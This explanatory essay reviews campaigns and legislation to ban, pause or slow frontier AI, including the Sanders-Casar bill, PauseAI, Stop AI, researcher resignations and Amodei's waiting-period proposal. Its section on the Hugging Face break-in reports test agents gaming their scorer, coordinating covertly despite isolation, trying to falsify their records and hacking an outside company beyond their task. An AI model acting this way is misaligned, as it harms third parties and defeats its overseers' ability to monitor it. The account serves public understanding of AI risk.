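An agreement like this needs politicians who want it, and ControlAI, a campaign group in London, tries to find them. Its staff brief legislators one at a time about the risk of extinction and ask them to publicly support binding rules. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call to regulate the most powerful AI systems. Supporting regulation is a much smaller step than supporting a prohibition, so fewer would vote for a ban. Alex Sobel's bill of September 2026 would put a ban into British law, but it is a private member's bill, and few of those pass without the government's help.

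In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026), the head of ControlAI, urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Two months earlier, in July, more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Governments often regulate a technology only after an accident. This works for aircraft and medicines because most people survive the accident, but an AI accident bad enough to convince every government might leave nobody able to respond. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the July incident, said she was not sure there would be another warning before it was too late.

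The incident can also support the opposite conclusion. People survived it, investigators learned a great deal from it, and OpenAI could change its controls afterward, as is supposed to happen when people learn from failure. Miotti's case is stronger if AI is improving so fast that the next failure will involve much more capable agents. Short timelines therefore matter more to when a ban should begin than to whether there should be one.

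### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders had been moving toward a ban for months. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The draft bill from Sanders's Senate office (2026) quoted both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement.

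On 3 September he went further in *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026), calling for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. He gave no date for the arrival of superintelligence. He relied mainly on the July incident and on AI leaders' admissions, such as Dario Amodei's remark that AI systems are "unpredictable and difficult to control". He argued that if the people building the technology say this, it is irresponsible to let them make it more powerful.

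Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced their bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence and immediately pause work on advanced AI (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). A summary of the bill defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, a threshold ten times MIRI's upper limit.

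The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. These conditions are administrative and don't require anyone to show that they have learned to control the technology. A president could shorten the pause by staffing the department quickly and approving lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

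According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, the department would also monitor frontier models throughout their development and use, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere.

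The sponsors present the pause as a way to make companies keep their promises. Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards could not keep up with their models. The bill would do more than enforce those promises, because it would take away the companies' right to judge when that had happened.

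*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who support the bill. The engineer, Swante Scholz, thinks that an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, opposed the proposal on the day Sanders announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps for years, and he has long wanted an AI agency, but he objects to a ban that is permanent and unilateral. The objection to permanence matters less than it seems to, since Congress can repeal the law whenever it likes, though the sponsors could have met it by copying the two conditions from the 2025 statement. The objection to acting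 unilaterally is more serious, because the bill makes a worldwide ban the goal of US policy but would require American companies to stop whether or not anyone else did.

### Would the bill outlaw today's AI?

In their early September summary, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many people would say that current models already meet that definition. The bill as introduced defines it more narrowly, as AI that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It is still unclear whether the comparison is with an average person or with the best experts.

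The bigger difficulty is a separate list of "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that these are traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the capacity to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Yet the sponsors said in their own September press release that today's models can do both. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations, so a company could not safely assume that its current model was legal.

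Reason is right about the wording. A court might question what "greatly accelerate" means, but the sponsors have already said that current models can automate research, and a model needs only one of the traits to meet the definition.

Sanders and Casar's answer, so far as they have published one, is that current frontier models are part of the problem. Casar has described them as "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled". A company might be able to keep its model by removing the dangerous capabilities under the new department's supervision, but this would be hard because the skills that let a model hack computers or speed up AI research overlap heavily with the programming skills that customers pay for. The sponsors could reasonably defend a law that withdraws some existing models from use, but they would have to acknowledge that it does so, and "pause" is a misleading name for such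 a law.

Better drafting could reduce the problem without removing it, as a comparison of the main definitions suggests.

| Text | What falls under the ban | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement, Future of Life Institute | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Nobody can test for it until someone has built it |
| Early September summary, Sanders and Casar | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks | Current models may qualify |
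| Bill as introduced, described by Stan | AI that beats human performance in most domains or tasks | Unclear which humans and which tasks count |
| Precursor traits, described by Reason | AI with any one of six traits, such as automating AI research | Current models qualify by the sponsors' own account |
| Draft agreement, Scher and colleagues | New training runs above 10^24 operations | Better methods make the limit too generous over time |

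A working ban has to start below superintelligence, so whatever legislators ban will also be present in useful systems. A limit based on training compute has the advantage that a company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts training. Legislators could also exempt models already on sale and ban precursor traits only above a measured level, but someone would have to choose that level without knowing where the danger begins.

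### Sanders's December speech and Casar's narrower ban

The bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI is a "national emergency". Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, notes that only the president can formally declare one, so the speech had no legal effect. But Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will control which bills get a vote from January, when Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill. It will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI.

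Sanders conceded in the speech that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said that he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). He also cited the November elections, in which voters passed 46 of 47 measures to restrict data centers, as an "unmistakable message". Those votes show that data centers are unpopular, but people oppose them for many reasons, including local ones. In a more relevant Politico poll, about two in three Americans said that there is at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity.

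Casar has suggested a smaller bill. In early November, the day after METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican support. The smaller bill fits the argument from short timelines better than the larger one does, because it targets the process that could shorten timelines further.

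But when the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed back to the larger bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it. AI already does part of the research at the leading companies, so a ban on any AI involvement would stop everyday work, while a ban on fully automated research might not apply until very late. Casar would have to choose a point between the two that an inspector inside a company could recognize.

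## Protest campaigns and resignations

Legislators would have to vote for any legal ban or pause, and few of them yet expect to lose their seats over AI. Protest groups want to change that. They cite short timelines as the reason to act now, but they disagree about whether to persuade politicians or obstruct companies, and about whether AI development should ever resume.

### PauseAI and the missing voters

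Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, two months after the open letter. PauseAI now has groups in more than 15 countries and spent less than $600,000 in its first three years.

PauseAI doesn't commit to a date. Its *Why we might have superintelligence sooner than most think*, written around 2024, cites former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15% chance of AGI in 2024. The group urges people to act on "the small chance that we could be months away". If the stakes are extinction, a 15% chance is enough reason to act. But the same reasoning supports a pause in any year when the chance is more than negligible, so it provides no way to judge when a pause would be too early.

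PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes two routes to a global pause. In one, a few countries start a treaty at a summit and others join, as happened with blinding laser weapons and with CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Those precedents are encouraging, but manufacturers had substitutes for CFCs and no country's economy depended on blinding lasers. The other route is to restrict the supply of chips. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used to train AI, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML, so one of these companies, or the government with leverage over it, could cut off everyone's supply. This route requires far fewer parties to agree, but AI companies would still have the chips they had already installed.

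Campaigners turn to protest because politicians who agree with them in private often do nothing. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told the group that she shared its view but needed more public support. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes (PauseAI's chief executive) conclude from cases like hers that better briefings won't be enough without voters who visibly care. They expect the breakthrough to follow a shocking event, when crowds far larger than PauseAI's membership briefly make a treaty possible, provided an organization is already there to direct them.

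The group hopes to reach critical mass in two to three years. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues forecast, two to three years is probably too slow, and the plan depends on the shocking event coming early. When the group wrote, it had money only until October 2026.

### Stop AI and the blockade

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki. The group wants governments to ban AGI permanently. That demand doesn't depend on a forecast, because if nobody should ever build AGI, it doesn't matter when it becomes possible. Short timelines matter more to the group's methods, since lobbying takes years. Stop AI promises on its website that non-violent movements can succeed quickly if enough people cooperate. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares Stop AI's approach to that of the British climate groups Extinction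 Rebellion and Just Stop Oil.

The group's target is 3.5% of the US population, according to Best of AI's *We meet the protesters who want to ban Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). That is about 12 million people. The same figure appears in political scientist Erica Chenoweth's research on campaigns to bring down governments or end occupations, and it may not apply to a ban that other countries must also obey.

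Before a sit-in at OpenAI's gate on 21 October 2024, Stop AI also claimed that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly blocking the entrances of AI offices and data centers. One of the organizers was more cautious in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, writing that a blockade could be a nuisance to the company and attract attention, but that stopping development would take many communities acting together. The organizer's view is more believable, since a blocked gate doesn't interrupt a training run in another state. In February 2025 police arrested three of the group's protesters, including Reichstadter.

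Late that year, a Stop AI leader said Kirchner had punched him in a dispute about the organization. Kirchner then disappeared, and OpenAI, fearing violence, locked down its San Francisco offices. The group expelled him, according to the encyclopedia entry *Stop AI*. PauseAI's leaders have a policy of publicly breaking with anyone who advocates violence, because they think even a loose association with it could destroy the movement's legitimacy.

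### Summits, hunger strikes and marches

PauseAI's first protest, in May 2023, brought a handful of people to Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. That November, members protested outside the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Governments at the summit signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophe. Meindertsma called it a small first step and asked for binding treaties. On 13 May 2024, before the next summit in Seoul, the group held protests in thirteen countries. AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit.

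In August 2025 more than 60 British politicians signed a PauseAI open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking those commitments. The company had not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, it gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, though Google might have given access anyway. This is the closest thing to a concession in PauseAI's record, though it concerned testing rather than a pause.

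The hunger strikers of September 2025 asked for more. Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and demanded that the company stop racing. In London, the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind and asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that the company would halt frontier work if the other leading companies did the same. Such a promise would avoid the main drawback of the 2023 pause, because a company that stops only when the others stop can't be left pausing alone. The company would still need some way to check that the others had stopped. Google DeepMind answered with a general statement that safety was a priority, and neither company met the strikers' demands.

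In February 2026, PauseAI's British branch and Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the present harms of AI, marched past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in King's Cross, London. PauseAI counted about 300 people and Pull the Plug counted 500. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the march was the largest protest ever held solely about the risks of AI. A year earlier, PauseAI UK's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. The march was small compared with the movement against data centers, which held protests across the United States in July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

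The branch imagines a future in which its protests double in size every seven months, a disaster short of extinction then frightens the public, and a million people march on Westminster. Starting from 300 people, doubling alone would take almost seven years to produce a million, so the scenario depends mostly on the disaster. A commenter multiplied a 50% chance that the doubling continues by a 10% chance of a suitable disaster and a 10% chance that the government responds, and got 0.5%. The organizer replied that a government is much more likely to respond after a disaster, and put the chance of the disaster itself at 30%. If the chance of a government response is then 50%, the estimate rises to 7.5%. The difference is large for a funder, but nobody has good evidence for any of these numbers.

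The branch has about 20 volunteers who each give more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who reliably turn up.

### How many people want a pause?

PauseAI cites support of 64% to 69% among Americans but doesn't give the poll questions or describe the samples. Other polls found less support. In April 2023 the research organization Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults about a pause on certain kinds of AI research, and estimated that 51% of the public would support it, 25% would oppose it and 20% would take neither side. YouGov's polls around the same time found 58% to 61% in favor. Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain the difference from YouGov's results.

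Wording matters a great deal in these polls because most people have not thought about the subject before the pollster calls. Mentioning that famous scientists are afraid gives respondents a reason to agree, and leaving out a neutral answer makes undecided people pick a side. Respondents may also be judging different proposals. A six-month pause on some research sounds like a small sacrifice. The 64% in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll agreed that superintelligence should wait until scientists think it safe, which sounds prudent to people who haven't considered how long that could take. A question that mentioned delayed medicines or a Chinese lead would probably get less support.

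The polls suggest that more people support a pause than oppose it. But they don't solve Bricmont's problem, because people can tell a pollster they want a pause and never think of it when they vote.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining research, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's understood them but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the posts.

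He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior figures who use measured language with the press express fear in private. In a TIME interview reprinted by The Bhutanese, he said he had talked to many colleagues before leaving and that most agreed about the danger. He said they stayed because of a kind of fatalism, believing that the race was happening and the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

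Two Anthropic researchers backed Coxon under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that more senior employees were more worried. These statements are good evidence that the fear is real inside Anthropic, but weaker evidence for Coxon's date, because Hubinger's decade runs to 2036.

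All of this was already public. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something as bad. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* expressed surprise that old news drew such a reaction. The first post reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), and had 172 million views by the time of *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Many earlier warnings had not spread like this, as Lichtenberg pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). One came from Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026 saying that the "world is in peril", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Coxon was probably easier to believe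 because the public had learned only weeks earlier that OpenAI's agents had hacked another company.

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there vested, though he kept his stake in OpenAI. This makes his warning hard to dismiss as marketing, as skeptics often do with such warnings. According to Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety and called it "far and away the most responsible player" of the two companies. He didn't think current models threatened civilization, but he feared what competition would push even a careful company to do next.

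Forlini (2026) complained that he had frightened people without telling them what to do. But in interviews he proposed that Anthropic and OpenAI could first agree on limits to recursive self-improvement, and that international agreements could follow. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* reports that he thought a temporary halt might be necessary in extreme circumstances. That is much less than PauseAI wants. Anthropic replied that it had always acknowledged the dangers, and that companies could benefit from legally enforceable ways to coordinate, which concedes much of his point about the race.

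Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei called for a slowdown. Coxon may have hastened that call, but in July more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for the means to slow down. Sanders endorsed Coxon's concerns and promised a bill he had announced the week before.

### Should safety researchers quit?

Yoshua Bengio went further on 8 October in an open letter to researchers, *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026). He argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the companies' aim of shipping the next model. He did not expect governments to regulate in time. He admitted that he had once played down the risks so that he could keep doing work he loved. He said he was not judging those who stayed, but asked them to reflect honestly on whether they wanted to be part of the effort.

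He also granted the main argument for staying, that insiders have information and resources nobody outside has. A safety researcher who quits may leave the company less careful without slowing it down. Coxon, however, worked on making models more capable, so his leaving slightly reduced the labor going into the AI race. Ralston aimed his November plea at people who do that kind of work. The argument for quitting is simpler in their case, although a rich company can usually hire a replacement.

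Short timelines make it harder to choose between staying at an AI company and resigning. If the dangerous models are two years away, the people inside will be the ones testing them, and an institute founded now may not finish its work. But someone who thinks that no team can make those models safe in two years has little to gain by staying to try. Bengio was recruiting as well as warning. He wants such people at nonprofits like his own, LawZero, which aims to build AI that is safe by design and had just received more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. Joe Benton instead left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, as he explained in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He will evaluate the companies from outside, where he can still apply his expertise to their models.

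### When a deadline passes

AGI did not arrive in 2024. Critics say that campaigners who keep warning of imminent catastrophe will lose their audience, possibly just before the danger comes. Da Rui and Fournes themselves give the best version of this worry when they observe that being early and wrong harms a politician far more than being wrong along with everyone else. They use this to explain why officials stay silent, but a legislator who backed a pause because AGI was months away would be harmed in the same way if it did not arrive.

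How much a missed date should count against a forecast depends on the probability the forecaster gave. Suppose someone gives even odds to two views, one with a 15% chance of AGI in a given year and one with a 1% chance. If the year passes without AGI, the probability of the first view drops from 50% to 0.85/(0.85 + 0.99), or about 46%. After four such years it is down to 35%. Had the first view given a 90% chance, one year without AGI would have cut its probability to 9%. The passing of 2024 therefore does little to discredit PauseAI's cautiously worded forecast, but readers tend to remember the year and forget the percentage. The same may happen with Amodei's statement in September 2026 that rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

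Campaigners reply that forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that superforecasters, people with a record of winning forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The site gives no date for superintelligence, which might take ten years or follow from a breakthrough tomorrow, and argues for acting soon because nobody knows. This argument is honest, and another year without superintelligence would not refute it. But because it names no date, it is a weak answer to a minister who asks why the pause has to start this year.

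Campaigners could tie their warnings to things people can observe. In 2024 PauseAI named two: AI that hacks better than the best hackers, and AI that does AI research better than the best researchers. Evaluators can test for both, and a group that guessed the wrong year for either would still have told the public what to watch for.

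## Slowing frontier AI instead of stopping it

PauseAI told the public to watch for AI that does AI research better than the best researchers. By the summer of 2026, many employees of AI companies thought this was close, and a growing number wanted progress to slow before then. Their best-known spokesman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, still rejects a halt, but wants companies to improve their models slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Whether this compromise is sensible depends on how much time the slowdown would gain and how easily companies could get around it.

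### What 1,171 employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. It says industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". It does not ask anyone to use that option yet, only for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it.

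The statement came out on 28 July (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week earlier, OpenAI had admitted that its agents had hacked another company.

Few of the people who could have carried out a pause signed the 2023 letter calling for one. This time the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Sundar Pichai had said the same about the proposed pause in 2023.

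The option to slow down is easier to endorse than a slowdown itself, because people who expect never to need the tools can support them as insurance, while people who want to stop tomorrow can support them as a first step. The signatories' comments show this range. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said that people must coordinate to slow it down to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, mentioned only a "possible need" for coordination, though he also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. The statement does not specify who would decide to use the tools, or on what evidence. Even so, building them early would shorten the time needed to set up an enforceable pause, which is useful to anyone who thinks a pause might be necessary.

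Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the signatories, soon went further. He said that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had shared safety standards.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

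The hacked company was Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw.

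METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Agents given impossible exercises began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for others in a software store they all used. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

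Within hours the agents had a way to produce the correct flag for any exercise without doing it. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating, so they spent most of their effort trying to fool it. They tried to falsify their records, and from 11 July about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up the scorer to check those records for cheating, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

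The agents cooperated more than one might expect, given that OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. One acted as an organizer and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Others risked failing their own exercise by running experiments to get information for the group. Agents also joined the attack despite noting in their reasoning that it went beyond their assigned task.

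OpenAI took about a week to realize what its agents had done. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to their own agents, and the company took responsibility on 21 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Any plan for a company to slow down at a warning sign depends on the company noticing the sign, and in this case the victim noticed it before OpenAI did.

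The investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. But the main facts don't depend on their reading of the transcripts, because OpenAI had already described the message board at a security conference three weeks earlier.

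Amodei says that every frontier company should act as if this incident had happened to it. He points out that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and thinks it would be a mistake to conclude only that OpenAI needs better containment. The case for that narrower conclusion is that the agents were trying to pass a test, they were running without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products, and OpenAI has since improved its monitoring and isolation.

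### Amodei's first essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave the incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had already described this change at the company, where engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. The increase shows how much of the work AI had taken over, though more code is not the same as more progress.

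Each reason makes the other more worrying. The July agents did little damage because they were not very capable. If capabilities grow quickly while behavior stays the same, the next group of agents could do much more. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

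He is worried about what agents will be able to do by some point between March and September 2027. He did not predict that they would do it, and his worry depends on agents being as badly behaved as those of July. This is a short timeline to one kind of disaster, and it provides little information about when AGI will arrive. It also leaves very little time for legislation, let alone a treaty.

Amodei proposed three steps:

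1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the same access as its employees. The evaluators check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

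Only the first step included a commitment, and only Anthropic made it. That step is meant to let outsiders confirm any slowdown a company later promises, which nobody could have done in 2023. It does not itself slow AI down. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord has recommended similar steps for the industry.

The second step is the one that would slow progress, and companies may not be able to take it by themselves. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and a court might not accept safety as a justification. A legal analysis in Lawfare says a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure, but is also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government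 support.

His rivals responded warmly. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" on X. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing down, and that OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen safeguards. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

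As reported, none of the three replies included a date or a limit. Musk had also endorsed the 2023 letter while setting up his own AI company. Still, a company leader who has publicly accepted the case for slowing down will find it harder to oppose a law that requires it.

### Part 2 and the waiting period

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut. This time he outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles:

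- **Risk assessment:** Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators:** Every frontier company has to accept what Anthropic accepted voluntarily in September.
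- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement:** Companies have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- **Pacing:** Companies may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

The speed limit is the newest idea. A company can now use a model to help develop its successor as soon as training ends. Under Amodei's proposal, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He compares the limit to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

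The company would not stop doing research during the wait. It would carry on with its previous model, so it would lose only the difference between the two. Suppose the new model would make research r times as fast as the old one does. A wait of d days then costs the company

d(1 − 1/r)

days of research at the new speed. If the new model is 20% faster, a 60-day wait costs 10 days. If it is twice as fast, the same wait costs 30 days. This simple version ignores the way that delays add up over several generations of models, but it shows why the control rod is a fair comparison. The wait has little effect while each model is only slightly better than the last, and a larger effect when progress takes off.

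Lifland estimated the full delay that the wait would cause to the milestones before superintelligence. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the full delay to superintelligence itself.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
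| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a wait of 60 days |

The two estimates are fairly close, but they are not independent, since both rely on the AI Futures Project's modeling. Lifland also assumes, generously, that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement to a model.

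A 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year, well short of the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. If longer waits had proportional effects, a company would have to wait almost six months after each new model to gain one year, though the figures for 14 and 60 days suggest that each extra day gains slightly less than the one before. An agency with the power to extend the wait could achieve the delay Amodei hopes for, but the period he suggests as a starting point is too short. His other principles might add some further delay.

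### Why he still rejects a pause

In the same essay, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

It is surprising that he calls a pause infeasible, because his own law would let the US government block any frontier training run in the country. A government with that power, and with evaluators inside every company, could enforce a pause at home but not in China, so his claim that a pause is infeasible depends on his first reason.

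His third reason makes the dispute partly factual. PauseAI also wants development to resume once people know how to build AI safely. Amodei thinks careful companies can learn this as they go, while most advocates of a pause think nobody is close to knowing it. The benefits he has in mind are mainly medical. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. On that view, some people would die because of a delay of months, and many more because of a delay of decades.

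### What Anthropic is doing now

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the wait. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though its staff may still use it for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) observes that the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 Amodei recommends shows the pressure on AI companies to keep up. Amodei defends the shorter wait on the grounds that it still prevents the company from using a new model to develop its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen it.

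Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The delay may well be substantial for Anthropic's business, but by Lifland's estimate it would delay dangerous AI by only two or three days.

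How Anthropic uses the time may matter more than the delay itself. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. This shifts people from capabilities research to safety research. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

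Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day it announced a six-week delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to other news, but executives who say investors won't let them slow down should have to explain why this case was different.

### Critics who want a stop

Some people think the whole approach is too timid. After reading Part 2, Häggström decided that his comparison with a driver in fog had been too generous, and that the car would slow only from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour. He assumed that there would be six more generations of models before Anthropic loses control, and that no progress would happen during the 14-day wait for each one, which gives a total delay of 84 days. The actual delay would probably be shorter because research would continue during the waits, and Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half as long.

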